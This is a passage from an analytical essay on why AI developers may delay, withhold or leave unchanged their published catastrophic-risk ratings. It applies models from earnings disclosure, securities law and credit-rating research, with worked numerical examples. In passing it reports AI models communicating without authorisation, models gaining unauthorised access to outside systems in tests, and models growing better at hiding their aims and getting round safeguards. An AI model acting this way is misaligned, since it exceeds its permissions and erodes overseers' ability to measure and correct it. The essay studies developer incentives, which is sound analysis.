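In 2026, tracing an incident could depend on a prompt from outside the company. According to Casar, Anthropic said that the earliest of its three incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. Casar saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The Next Web reported that Anthropic also needed an outside tip to learn, in April, that a few contractors had used a stolen access key to run its models, including Mythos Preview, for unauthorized work.

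These cases don't show Anthropic exploiting the difficulty of tracing. It could hardly have counted on incidents staying secret when it didn't know about them, and it disclosed them once it did. But a less scrupulous developer would see a reason not to look for incidents, since it would have to disclose or hide any it found. Outside testers weaken that reason. The UK AI Security Institute found and published the misbehaviour of Mythos 5 in its own test, and Anthropic had no say in whether the incident became public.

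A developer may also decide to wait for the next report. Suppose it thinks the yearly chance of an incident is equally likely to be 4 per cent or 20 per cent, which averages 12 per cent, and expects tests within three months to settle which. If it raises its rating now, it loses 6 but avoids an expected loss of 60 × 0.12, or 7.2, for a net gain of 1.2. If it waits, it keeps the lower rating for three months and raises it only if the tests point to 20 per cent. Three quarters of the year's risk, or 15 per cent, would then remain, so raising the rating would lose it 6 but avoid an expected loss of 9, for a net gain of 3. The chance of that result is one half, so waiting is worth 1.5. This is more than the 1.2 from raising the rating now, so the developer waits, even though its estimate of 12 per cent is already above the 10 per cent threshold for raising.

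With the same spread of 8 points on either side, the average would have to exceed 12.8 per cent before raising the rating at once became the better choice. That is a modest change, but a developer can repeat the argument for waiting before every report, as long as it expects better evidence by the next one.

If a developer waits, someone may later prove that its staff had suspected something. Casar asked whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned it of such an incident. He also noted that in late May an internal team at OpenAI had seen models communicating without authorisation, and that nobody had escalated the matter. If proof of an ignored warning adds 30 to the developer's loss from an incident, three months of waiting carries a 3 per cent chance of that extra loss, or an expected loss of 0.9. The value of waiting falls from 1.5 to 0.6, and the developer does better to raise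 its rating now.

### Changing one's mind

A developer may also hesitate to change a rating in either direction, because people may conclude that it was not very good at assessing the risk. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modeled this problem with a manager who makes a series of investment decisions about one project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates what he has learned. Later he becomes too conservative and will not change his investments even when new information justifies a change.

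The same motive produces both mistakes, and an invented example shows how. Two assessors are trying to estimate a fixed risk. Each starts with a typical error of 10 points on some scale and takes one new reading before each report. The able assessor's readings are typically off by 7 points and the less able assessor's by 20. If both combine their readings honestly, giving more weight to more reliable ones, the typical size of their changes is:

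| Report | Able assessor | Less able assessor |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.2 points | 4.5 points |
| Second | 3.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Third | 2.4 points | 3.1 points |

In the first report, a large change suggests ability, because an able assessor has good reason to trust its reading. By the third report, an able assessor is already close to the truth, so a large change suggests that its earlier estimates were poor. An assessor that cares about its reputation will therefore revise too much at first and too little later.

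Prendergast and Stole predict that assessors will over-react when they have no earlier judgement of their own to defend. Among AI developers, this would apply to a company publishing its first risk report, a new safety team that can blame its predecessors for earlier ratings, or anyone rating a threat for the first time. The exaggeration could go in either direction, because an assessor shows off its information by departing from what people already believed. If people expected serious danger, an unusually reassuring rating might impress them most.

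Anthropic's four successive ratings of "very low" would fit the later, conservative stage, but they would fit the inaction band just as well, or a company that honestly saw no reason to change. The example also assumes that the risk stays fixed, whereas the risk from AI models changes. If readers know that a developer has released a much more capable model since its last report, a higher rating won't necessarily make them think less of the old one. Changing a rating should hurt a developer's reputation most when the models are the same and only the developer's opinion of them has changed.

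Changing one's mind does not always look bad. *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols* (Li, 2005) considers an expert who reports twice, each time using a new piece of information. The second piece is better than the first, and the improvement may be larger for a talented expert than for a mediocre one. The mediocre expert is then tempted to repeat his first report, risking being wrong twice for the chance to be right twice and earn the highest reward. The talented expert trusts his new information more and follows it.

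Suppose that a talented expert's two pieces of information conflict 42 per cent of the time and a mediocre one's 50 per cent. If both report honestly, and observers initially think the two types are equally common, changing a report lowers the probability that the expert is talented to 46 per cent. But if the mediocre expert conceals two in five of his conflicts, he changes his report only 30 per cent of the time, and changing a report then raises the probability that the expert is talented to 58 per cent.

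In Li's model this is more likely when the decision depends heavily on how accurate the reports are. Decisions about wars and major economic reforms are like this, and decisions about dangerous AI models seem to be too. But Li assumes that everyone eventually learns the truth, and a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the risk was 0.05 per cent or 2 per cent. Readers who can't check a developer's accuracy may judge it by its consistency instead, in which case leaving the rating unchanged is safest for its reputation.

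### When lowering is harder

Lowering a rating can bring a loss instead of the small gain assumed for the inaction band. Had Anthropic gone back to "very low" in September 2026, while Casar was still waiting for the logs, it would have looked complacent at best. In the two-rating model, a developer that would lose anything by lowering its rating never does so, even when the chance of an incident falls to zero. A developer may also lose by lowering its rating if customers take danger as a sign of power, because its models would then sound less impressive.

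Lowering a rating also takes more evidence than raising one. The developer that thinks the yearly chance of an incident is equally likely to be 4 or 20 per cent starts with an average estimate of 12 per cent. A year with an incident raises that estimate to about 17 per cent, while a year without one lowers it only to about 11. With no other evidence, it would take 15 years without an incident for the estimate to fall below 5 per cent, the level at which the developer lowers its rating in the basic case. By then, it would have replaced its models many times.

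Better tests could speed this up, but some tests are getting worse. Anthropic's most concrete measures of its models' research ability no longer register improvements, so it would struggle to show that the risk from automated R&D had returned to "very low". OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra. A developer that has treated a model as dangerous because it can't rule the danger out must either rule it out or show that its safeguards are good enough to reverse the decision, whereas one convincing demonstration of a dangerous ability is enough to justify the original decision.

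A developer that foresees this will think harder before raising its rating. It may reasonably decide that a temporary scare doesn't justify a permanent label, particularly one that brings delays. Critics who want developers to raise their ratings readily therefore have some reason to let developers lower them again when the evidence is good. Before developers relax a rule, thezvi wants them to make some real sacrifices, even if they now think the rule is foolish.

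Lowering a rating is easier when the change is less visible. During 2026 Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models, according to The Next Web, and rewrote two of its thresholds. It may have had good reasons for all three changes. Looser safeguards directly benefit paying users, who meet fewer refusals, and a reworded threshold attracts much less attention than a lower rating. If raising a rating does a developer more harm than lowering it, as the two-rating model assumes, ratings will tend to stay too low. They will tend to stay too high if lowering does more harm, while the developer makes its concessions in the safeguards and definitions behind the ratings.

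## What earnings guidance shows about companies and bad news

Many listed companies publish earnings guidance, a forecast of their own profits. Managers usually know before investors when a quarter is going badly, and they can warn investors early or wait for the official results. An AI developer whose staff have begun to doubt its risk rating faces a similar choice. Economists can compare a company's forecast with the profit it later reports, so far more is known about guidance than about risk ratings.

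### Why silence should not work

In theory, a company should find it hard to withhold bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed how sceptical buyers can force sellers to disclose it, a process economists call unravelling.

Suppose five companies are for sale, worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Each owner knows the value of their own company and can prove it or say nothing, but cannot lie. Buyers know the five values but not which company has which. If every owner keeps quiet, buyers will pay the average, 30, for any of the companies. The owners of the two best ones then do better by proving what they have, which lowers the average of the rest:

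| Companies still silent | What buyers pay for a silent one | Who speaks up next |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | The owners of 40 and 50 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | The owner of 30 |
| 10, 20 | 15 | The owner of 20 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Only the owner of the worst company stays silent, and buyers correctly take silence to mean the worst.

By this reasoning, a developer that publishes no risk rating should expect everyone to assume that its models are as dangerous as any in the industry, and should hurry to publish one. Yet in August 2026 The Next Web knew of no rival that had published anything comparable to Anthropic's report. The argument must fail somewhere, and it rests on several assumptions:

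- Buyers know that the owner has the information.
- Disclosing it costs the owner nothing.
- The owner can stay silent but cannot lie.
- Buyers notice silence and draw the right conclusion.
- Everyone agrees about which news is good.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered what happens when outsiders cannot tell whether a company has any news. Suppose that out of 100 companies, 50 have owners who don't know what their company is worth, and these companies are worth 30 on average. Another 20 have owners who know that their company is worth only 10 or 20 (15 on average) and are hiding it. Buyers who cannot tell these 70 companies apart will pay (50 × 30 + 20 × 15) ÷ 70, or about 25.7, for each, so an owner whose company is worth 20 gains by keeping quiet.

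If nine in ten owners know what their company is worth, a company whose owner stays silent is valued at only about 17.1. The owner of a company worth 20 then discloses its value, and only owners who know their company is worth 10 still hide it. Laws that require developers to assess their models should have a similar effect, because they make ignorance a less believable excuse for silence.

Disclosure may also cost a company money, for instance by helping competitors. Verrecchia (1983) showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* that companies then withhold news that isn't good enough to justify the expense. If proving a company's value costs 7, the unravelling in the table stops one step early. The owner of the company worth 20 would be left with 13 after proving its value, but can get 15 by staying silent.

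The theory's assumption that companies cannot lie is the one that fits AI developers least. A developer cannot prove that its risk is "very low" the way an owner can prove a valuation, and nobody else can easily prove that it isn't. A developer with bad news can therefore publish a reassuring rating instead of staying silent. Unravelling works better on the evidence behind a rating, such as logs and test results, which a developer either hands over or withholds. According to the theory, Representative Casar should have assumed the worst when Anthropic withheld the logs of its incidents. He did not, but he also gave the company no credit for its assurances.

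### What companies do with bad news

Companies seem to hold back bad news. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, tested this by comparing how share prices reacted to good and bad announcements. These were changes in dividends and in managers' forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, a review of the study. Suppose a company learns five pieces of news, each worth 1 per cent of its share price. If managers release good news as it arrives, the price rises by about 1 per cent each time. If they save up bad news until they can no longer hide it, the price drops by 5 per cent at once. Kothari and colleagues found that prices fell more on bad news than they rose on good news, and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news.

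This evidence is indirect, since nobody saw what the managers knew or when. Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2011) offer another explanation, a model in which prices react more strongly to bad news even though managers have not been holding it back to release later. Managers in the model who have a long-term stake in the company disclose very good and very bad news but nothing in between, partly because the market's response helps to guide investment.

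In *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, Bao, Kim and colleagues used short selling, in which traders bet that a share price will fall, as a sign of bad news. They counted only the short selling that ordinary factors could not explain, compared it with companies' guidance and official filings, and found that managers generally withhold bad news. Managers withheld less when they faced a higher risk of lawsuits, and more when they had stronger reasons to support the share price.

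Much of the news that companies hide eventually comes out in their official results. *Voluntary Disclosure Incentives and Earnings Informativeness* finds that, relative to other sources of news, investors learn more from results in bad quarters than in good ones. The difference is larger when managers have not volunteered the news, and when they have sold more of their company's shares than they bought.

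Some companies do warn early. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, followed 93 randomly chosen NASDAQ companies from 1981 to 1990. They made only about one voluntary disclosure for every ten quarterly earnings announcements, but they gave advance notice of about a quarter of large negative surprises, compared with fewer than a tenth of other results. Skinner attributed the difference to fear of lawsuits and of losing investors' trust.

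Companies also tended to give good news as a figure or range for the year's earnings, and bad news as a general statement about the current quarter. A vague warning is harder to prove wrong than a specific forecast, and it may be all that a manager can honestly offer halfway through a bad quarter. AI developers publish both good and bad ratings in words, so readers cannot use this difference in form to judge them.

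Executives describe mixed motives. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. Many said they released bad news faster than good news to avoid lawsuits and earn a reputation for openness. Others admitted to delaying it to study it, package it with other news, or see whether things improved. About 70 per cent said the fear of setting a precedent limited what they disclosed. A developer that publishes one detailed risk report has the same worry, because leaving something out of the next report will look suspicious.

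Mukherjee, Wang and Okur found in 2025 that the most able managers also tend to delay bad news, and that lenders and investors accept the delay more readily when a company's culture shows strong integrity. If readers of risk reports behave the same way, they will more readily accept delays from a developer known for candour.

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed its three cybersecurity incidents a week after it began the review that found them, but it did not correct its rating for biological weapons until about four months after it closed the gap in its filters. The incidents involved other organisations' systems, so those organisations might have exposed them, whereas the filters were internal. That would explain the difference in speed, but so would the number of exchanges Anthropic had to search.

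### Whether warnings pay

Shareholders do not seem to reward an early warning, at least at first. Kasznik and Lev (1995), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, studied companies that were about to surprise the market with unusually good or bad earnings. About half said nothing beforehand, and fewer than one in ten published a numerical forecast of earnings or sales. Companies facing a disappointment were more likely to speak up. But the share prices of those that did fell further in total than those of companies that kept quiet about similarly disappointing earnings.

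Investors may have been punishing honesty, or the companies that warned may have had other problems as well. *Is Openness Penalized?* (Tucker, 2007) corrected statistically for the bad news that earnings figures leave out. Shares in companies that warned still did worse up to five days after the earnings announcement, but the difference had gone three months later. That may be too late for a manager who mainly cares about next week's share price.

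Early warnings do not obviously prevent lawsuits. Skinner (1997), in *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits*, found that companies had volunteered information more often in quarters that led to lawsuits than in other quarters. This doesn't show that the warnings caused the lawsuits, because worse news gives managers more reason to warn and shareholders more reason to sue. Early disclosure may also make a case cheaper to settle. Field, Lowry and Shu (2005), in *Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?*, tried to separate the effect of disclosure from that of the bad news itself, and found no evidence that disclosure triggers lawsuits and some evidence that it deters certain kinds.

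Changes in the law provide another test, but the results conflict. Houston and colleagues (2019), as described by the American Accounting Association, studied a court decision that made it harder to sue in the United States over shares bought on foreign exchanges. Companies with more of their shares trading abroad cut back more on issuing forecasts, so the threat of lawsuits had apparently been encouraging openness. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), however, found that high-technology companies issued more forecasts after Congress made shareholder suits harder in 1995. The studies may differ because the 1995 law specifically protected forecasts, which reduced the risk of being punished for an honest mistake. Fear of that punishment discourages disclosure, whereas fear of being punished for silence encourages it.

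The best time for a company to disclose may also depend on news about the market. In the model in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, bad news about the market can prompt companies to release their own at once, while good market news slows them down. In the example with ignorant owners, an owner hid a value of 20 because buyers would pay 25.7 for a silent company. If bad market news cuts that price to 18, and the owner can still prove a value of 20, it makes sense to disclose it. Peter DeMarzo of Stanford Graduate School of Business (2012) notes that market shocks tend to bring many reports of individual companies' troubles, but happy events don't bring a similar amount of good news.

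A more flattering explanation for such clusters is that companies disclose more when investors need information. Hail, Wang and Zhang (2024) expected companies to do this whether the news was good or bad. Their study of companies in 33 countries from 2004 to 2019 found that companies disclosed more, and sooner, after extreme share price movements had left investors uncertain.

Anthropic's disclosures in the summer of 2026 also came soon after bad news from OpenAI. The incidents don't fit the clustering model well, because Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's news prompted it to look for them. The higher rating fits better, because Anthropic's staff could have chosen "low" earlier in the year. At that time it would have made the company look worse than its rivals, but by August OpenAI had problems of its own.

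### When nobody can check the forecast

If a company forecasts earnings of $1.00 a share and then reports 80 cents, investors can see that it missed its forecast. No scheduled report tests a rating of catastrophic risk in this way. If a developer puts the yearly risk at 0.1 per cent and a critic puts it at 2 per cent, it would take about 36 years without a catastrophe to double the odds that the developer is right rather than the critic. By then, neither figure would describe the models in use. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the developer's figure, but the rating is meant to warn people before one happens.

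The most relevant evidence therefore comes from forecasts that are hard to check. Rogers and Stocken (2005) found in *Credibility of Management Forecasts* that managers slanted their forecasts more when investors would struggle to detect it. The direction depended on what the managers stood to gain, such as a better price for shares they were about to trade or less competition from rivals. Investors seemed to allow for the predictable bias in good-news forecasts but not in bad-news ones. If this carries over to AI, readers will be suspicious of a "very low" risk rating and too trusting of a higher one.

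The finding that managers delay bad news probably applies to AI developers too, and their delays could be longer. Managers who withhold news of a poor quarter know that the results will reveal it within weeks, but a developer that privately doubts a rating can keep those doubts out of report after report unless an incident or an outside reviewer exposes them. The developer may also have an honest reason to leave the rating unchanged, since it could be in the inaction band.

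Tucker's reassuring result is less likely to hold for AI developers. The penalty for warning may fade because, after three months, investors have also learned the bad news about the companies that kept quiet. A developer that raises its risk rating may never benefit from such a comparison, because its rivals can keep the same worries to themselves for years and continue to look safer.

The research on lawsuits also applies to the factual claims that support a rating. Whether filters were running, or whether a test computer had internet access, can be checked just as a profit figure can. A false claim can therefore be exposed, much as wrong earnings guidance is on results day, though perhaps only when someone checks.

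### The legal cost of understating risk

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

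A developer that rated its risk "very low" and turned out to be wrong would therefore not necessarily have broken the law. It would face more legal risk if staff had told management that the rating was indefensible, or if nobody had done the work to support it. A false claim that a particular safeguard was running would be easier to prosecute than a questionable rating.

SB 53 also bans large developers from misstating how well they follow their own published safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework makes no binding commitments about internal use. Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary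 for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version. Both accounts may be right, since a company can want a strict law and still be careful about what it promises under it.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and covers false statements as well as missing reports. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for answering its requests with misleading information. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that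 Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A full year at that pace would put the EU maximum at about $2 billion, roughly two thousand times California's limit for one violation.

US securities law could cost a developer even more, but only once it has investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material misstatement or misleading omission in its registration statement, even if the mistake was innocent. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 in November 2026. If a misstatement made the price fall to $60, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total.

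A risk rating is largely an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company does not believe it or omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A company that called its risk "low" without mentioning that its best tests had stopped working might fail that standard.

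The 1995 law gives extra protection to forecasts by listed companies. A company is not liable for a forecast if it attaches meaningful warnings about what could make the forecast wrong, or if the people suing cannot prove that the company knew it was false. Congress excluded forecasts made in initial public offerings, although courts may still protect them under a similar but narrower doctrine. The law also does not protect statements of present fact. In cases against Alphabet and Facebook, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over warnings that presented an event as a possible risk when it had already happened.

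### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement a company needs before it first sells shares to the US public, on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the filing's section on risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The Associated Press counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in Anthropic's filing, and 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Length alone shows little, because lawyers can easily add boilerplate warnings. The wording is more informative, particularly when compared with that of the August risk report.

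Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) and Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quote the filing at length. On several subjects it sounds more worried than the report does:

| Subject | Risk report, August 2026 | S-1, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Low risk from misalignment | People inside and outside the company fear "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
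| Concealment | Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims |
| AI research | Significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast | The company may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| Weapons | Models may give significant help with novel weapons, but cannot replace scarce experts | The most capable models could give malicious actors "meaningful assistance" |
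| Safeguards | Likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment | Incomplete, already circumvented at times, and may fail |

Most of these differences arise because the documents have different purposes. The misalignment rating covers only present models, whereas the S-1 covers anything that might later lower the share price. A company can believe, without contradiction, that its present models are fairly safe and that its future ones may not be.

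Two of the comparisons are harder to dismiss. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged in August that many of its claims about misalignment would fail if its models had strong covert abilities. In the S-1, it warned investors that models were getting better at concealment and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The models may still be poor at hiding things, but if this trend continues, the argument behind the rating may fail.

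The warning about acceleration also weakens the August rating for automated research. If Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred", it might also miss the doubling of pace meant to serve as an early warning.

Readers disagreed about how frank the S-1 was. Mills called it "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz thought it played down the danger, partly because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence on existential risk begins "Concerns have been raised", which does not commit Anthropic to sharing those concerns. It also gives no probability, although Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. The risk report is calmer, but in it Anthropic states and defends its own judgement.

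Anthropic could hardly have left the danger out of its prospectus. Before the filing, The State of AI, a commentary site, pointed out that one of the company's alignment leads had spoken publicly about the danger under his own name, so a prospectus that played it down would have contradicted a serving employee. Anthropic also took care not to present past events as mere possibilities. It wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Mills reports that the company also said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

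Securities law also explains what the filing leaves out. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. The law protects people who might lose money on the shares, and a company can comply without estimating how many other people an accident might harm. Anthropic did warn that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, but that matters to investors because the company would have to bear the loss.

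None of this put buyers off. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion and that the shares closed their first day, 19 November, 17 per cent above the offer price. Nobody knows what price the shares would have reached without the warnings, and most buyers had probably heard them before. Still, the sale gives little support to a developer that keeps its risk rating at "very low" because it fears how investors would react.

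The listing changes Anthropic's incentives for its next risk report, due by about February 2027. Shareholders can now sue if a misleading report costs them money. Bao and colleagues found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits withheld less bad news, but also that managers with more reason to support the share price withheld more. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* raises a related concern that managers paid in shares they can sell soon may be tempted to hold back bad news until they have sold. The incentive to support the share price will most affect a rating in words, because shareholders would find it much harder to challenge in court than a false statement about a filter.

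## What credit ratings show about slow and lenient raters

A credit rating is more like an AI risk rating than a profit forecast is, because it also judges how likely something bad is to happen. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA for the safest down to D for a borrower in default. Each step on the scale is called a notch. An agency lowers the grade when it comes to see a borrower as riskier, so a credit downgrade corresponds to an AI developer's upward revision of its own risk rating. Economists know which borrowers defaulted, so they can tell when agencies were too generous or too slow.

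### How the agencies earn their money

When John Moody began grading American railway bonds in 1909, investors paid for the ratings. In the early 1970s the agencies started charging the issuers (the companies and governments that sell the bonds), partly because photocopiers let investors read the rating books without paying (Jeon and Lovo, 2013, *Credit Rating Industry*). An issuer pays one fee for an assessment and another if it wants the grade published. An issuer that dislikes its likely grade can keep it private and try another agency. Agencies therefore have a financial reason to please the issuers they grade.

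Reputation is supposed to keep the agencies honest. If an agency's AAA bonds keep defaulting, investors will stop believing its grades, and issuers will stop paying for them. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled when this works. In a 2009 version of the paper, an agency privately learns, with some chance of error, whether an investment is good or bad. Only bad investments can default. If one defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied, and ignore a liar from then on. An agency that thinks an investment is bad will say so only if:

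fee for a good grade < accuracy of its information × chance that a bad investment defaults × future profits

Suppose an agency's information is right 90 per cent of the time, bad investments default 20 per cent of the time, and the agency's future profits are worth 100. Lying has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.2 × 100, or 18, so the agency will not lie for a fee of 10. If a boom cuts the default rate to 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to 4.5 and the agency will lie for the same fee. Booms may also bring in more investors who take grades at face value, and issuers will then pay more for good grades.

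A second agency does not necessarily help, because it gives the issuer another chance at a favourable grade. In the model, agencies become honest if issuers must pay them in advance whatever the grade, but they may then work less carefully.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. As an invented example, suppose an agency can gain 10 by inflating its grades for complex products. Investors catch it one time in four, and it then loses future business worth 20 in complex products and 60 elsewhere. The expected loss is a quarter of 80, or 20, so the agency stays honest. If the complex business grows fivefold, the gain rises to 50 but the expected loss rises only to 40, a quarter of 160, so the agency inflates its grades.

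OpenAI and Anthropic are like the second agency because they earn nearly all their money from the models they rate. Google also has a large advertising business, but this would make it more careful only if advertisers left because of a misleading risk report, which seems unlikely.

Mathis and colleagues also found that, in their model, an agency that depends on rating complex products is certain to inflate its grades once its reputation is good enough. Investors cannot tell an agency that always tells the truth from one that does so only when that is profitable. The second kind can build trust with honest grades, charge more as trust grows, and then exploit that trust by inflating grades. A developer's record of candid risk reports is therefore weaker evidence about its next report if it suddenly has much more to gain from a reassuring one.

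A rater that loses its reputation can become more lenient. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, studied S&P after a procedural mistake shut it out of much of the market for rating securities backed by commercial mortgages. S&P then eased its standards relative to other agencies and won back some of the business.

Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than the choice of who paid for them. Until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US regulators to stop relying on ratings, many rules used them to limit what banks and funds could hold, so a good rating was valuable even if nobody believed it. Lawmakers would create a similar problem for AI if they excused developers from safety duties for rating their own risk "very low".

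### Generous adjustments before 2008

The best-known rating failure involved collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans or bonds that banks cut into slices and sell. The lowest slices absorb the first losses, so the top slice can be much safer than the average loan in the bundle. Jeon and Lovo report that about 60 per cent of such structured products worldwide had AAA grades, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of corporate bonds.

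In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the grades of 916 CDOs with the results of the rating agency's own statistical model. The agency often made the AAA slice larger than the model implied. In a draft of the study, Griffin and Tang (2009) found that 84 per cent of the adjustments enlarged the AAA slice, and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the share of the CDO rated AAA.

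The agency increased the AAA share most for the CDOs with the worst results from the model. Among the fifth with the smallest AAA slices, the model would have given AAA to 42.6 per cent of the CDO, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. Among the fifth with the largest, the agency added almost nothing to the model's 85.3 per cent. CDOs of quite different quality therefore looked more alike.

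Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by likely factors such as insurance or the manager's experience, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Both findings suggest that the analysts did not know something that the model left out. The agency had also relaxed its default standard. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the standard for AA. With both problems taken into account, the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating, eight notches lower.

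Competition seems to have contributed, though how is less clear. According to *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, agencies adjusted their grades upwards when a competitor made more lenient assumptions. AAA slices with grades from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a grade from only one, which is hard to explain if issuers were simply hiding the worse of two grades. But Jeon and Lovo cite a study by Benmelech and Dlugosz that points the other way, finding that slices with a single grade were more likely to be downgraded later.

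Griffin and Tang could measure the adjustments because they could compare the agency's grades with its model. Anthropic has published no formula that turns its evidence into a rating, so outsiders cannot separate the evidence from management's adjustments. In August 2026 it rated all four of its main threats "low", although the evidence for each was very different. It may have treated the worst threats generously, but it could also have used "low" honestly, because the word covers a very wide range of risk.

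### The response to downgrades and upgrades

Investors pay more attention to bad news from the agencies than to good news. Holthausen and Leftwich (1986), in *The effect of bond rating changes on common stock prices*, found that share prices fell after downgrades but did not respond to upgrades. *Bankruptcy Probability Changes and the Differential Informativeness of Bond Upgrades and Downgrades* lists two later studies with the same result for shares. Reddy, Bosman and Mirza found the same pattern in S&P 500 companies from 2006 to 2015, although they saw weak signs of a response to upgrades after the 2008 crisis.

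Hand, Holthausen and Leftwich (1992), in *The Effect of Bond Rating Agency Announcements on Bond and Stock Prices*, found that bond prices moved after both upgrades and downgrades. Upgrades therefore seem to contain some news for bondholders.

Shareholders ignore upgrades, perhaps because companies publicise good news and delay bad news. By the time an agency raises a company's grade, shareholders have probably heard why. AI developers also advertise their safety work, so people might learn little from a lower risk rating.

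If people respond to AI ratings in the same way, a developer loses more by raising its risk rating than it gains by lowering it, as assumed in the two-rating model. An AI developer also has a stronger reason than a credit agency to avoid giving bad news, because a downgrade hurts the rated company's shareholders, while a developer that raises its own risk rating takes the loss itself.

### Slow by policy

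Jeon and Lovo describe several downgrades that came very late. The three main agencies still rated the energy company Enron as a relatively safe investment a few days before it went bankrupt in 2001, and they rated the bank Lehman Brothers the same way on the morning it failed in 2008. Moody's left Greece's grade unchanged from 2003 until December 2009, then cut it by nine notches in fifteen months.

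Agencies are slow partly because they choose to rate "through the cycle", which means they try to ignore changes in a borrower's finances that they expect to be temporary. Altman and Rijken (2004), in *How rating agencies achieve rating stability*, showed that this explains only part of the stability. Agencies also wait to change a rating until it is wrong by more than a certain amount, and even then they correct only part of the error.

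Altman and Rijken (2005) quantified this policy in a follow-up, *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness*. They predicted defaults from public information, such as a company's size, debts and market value, and compared the predictions with S&P's grades from 1981 to 2001. S&P's behaviour best fitted a rule of changing a grade only when it was wrong by more than 1.8 notches, and then correcting about 70 per cent of the error for downgrades and 60 per cent for upgrades.

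Suppose a company's finances suddenly worsen by 3 notches. Under this rule, the agency lowers the grade by 2.1, which leaves it 0.9 too high. The agency will downgrade again if the finances worsen by more than another 0.9, but will upgrade only if they improve by more than 2.7. The next change is therefore more likely to be another downgrade. This example uses fractions of a notch, although real grades move in whole notches.

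The gap of 1.8 notches is much like the inaction band in the two-rating model. Agencies changed 5.6 per cent of their grades in a typical quarter. Altman and Rijken estimated that agencies would have changed 27 per cent if they had taken the same long view but not deliberately delayed. Compared with predictions that responded at once, agencies downgraded about half a year late and upgraded about three quarters of a year late.

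This made the grades less useful for predicting defaults in the following year. On a scale where random guesses score 0 and perfect predictions score 100, the through-the-cycle approach as a whole lowered the agencies' score by 8 points, and their better information raised it by only 2. Over six years, however, the grades were about 1 point more accurate than the predictions.

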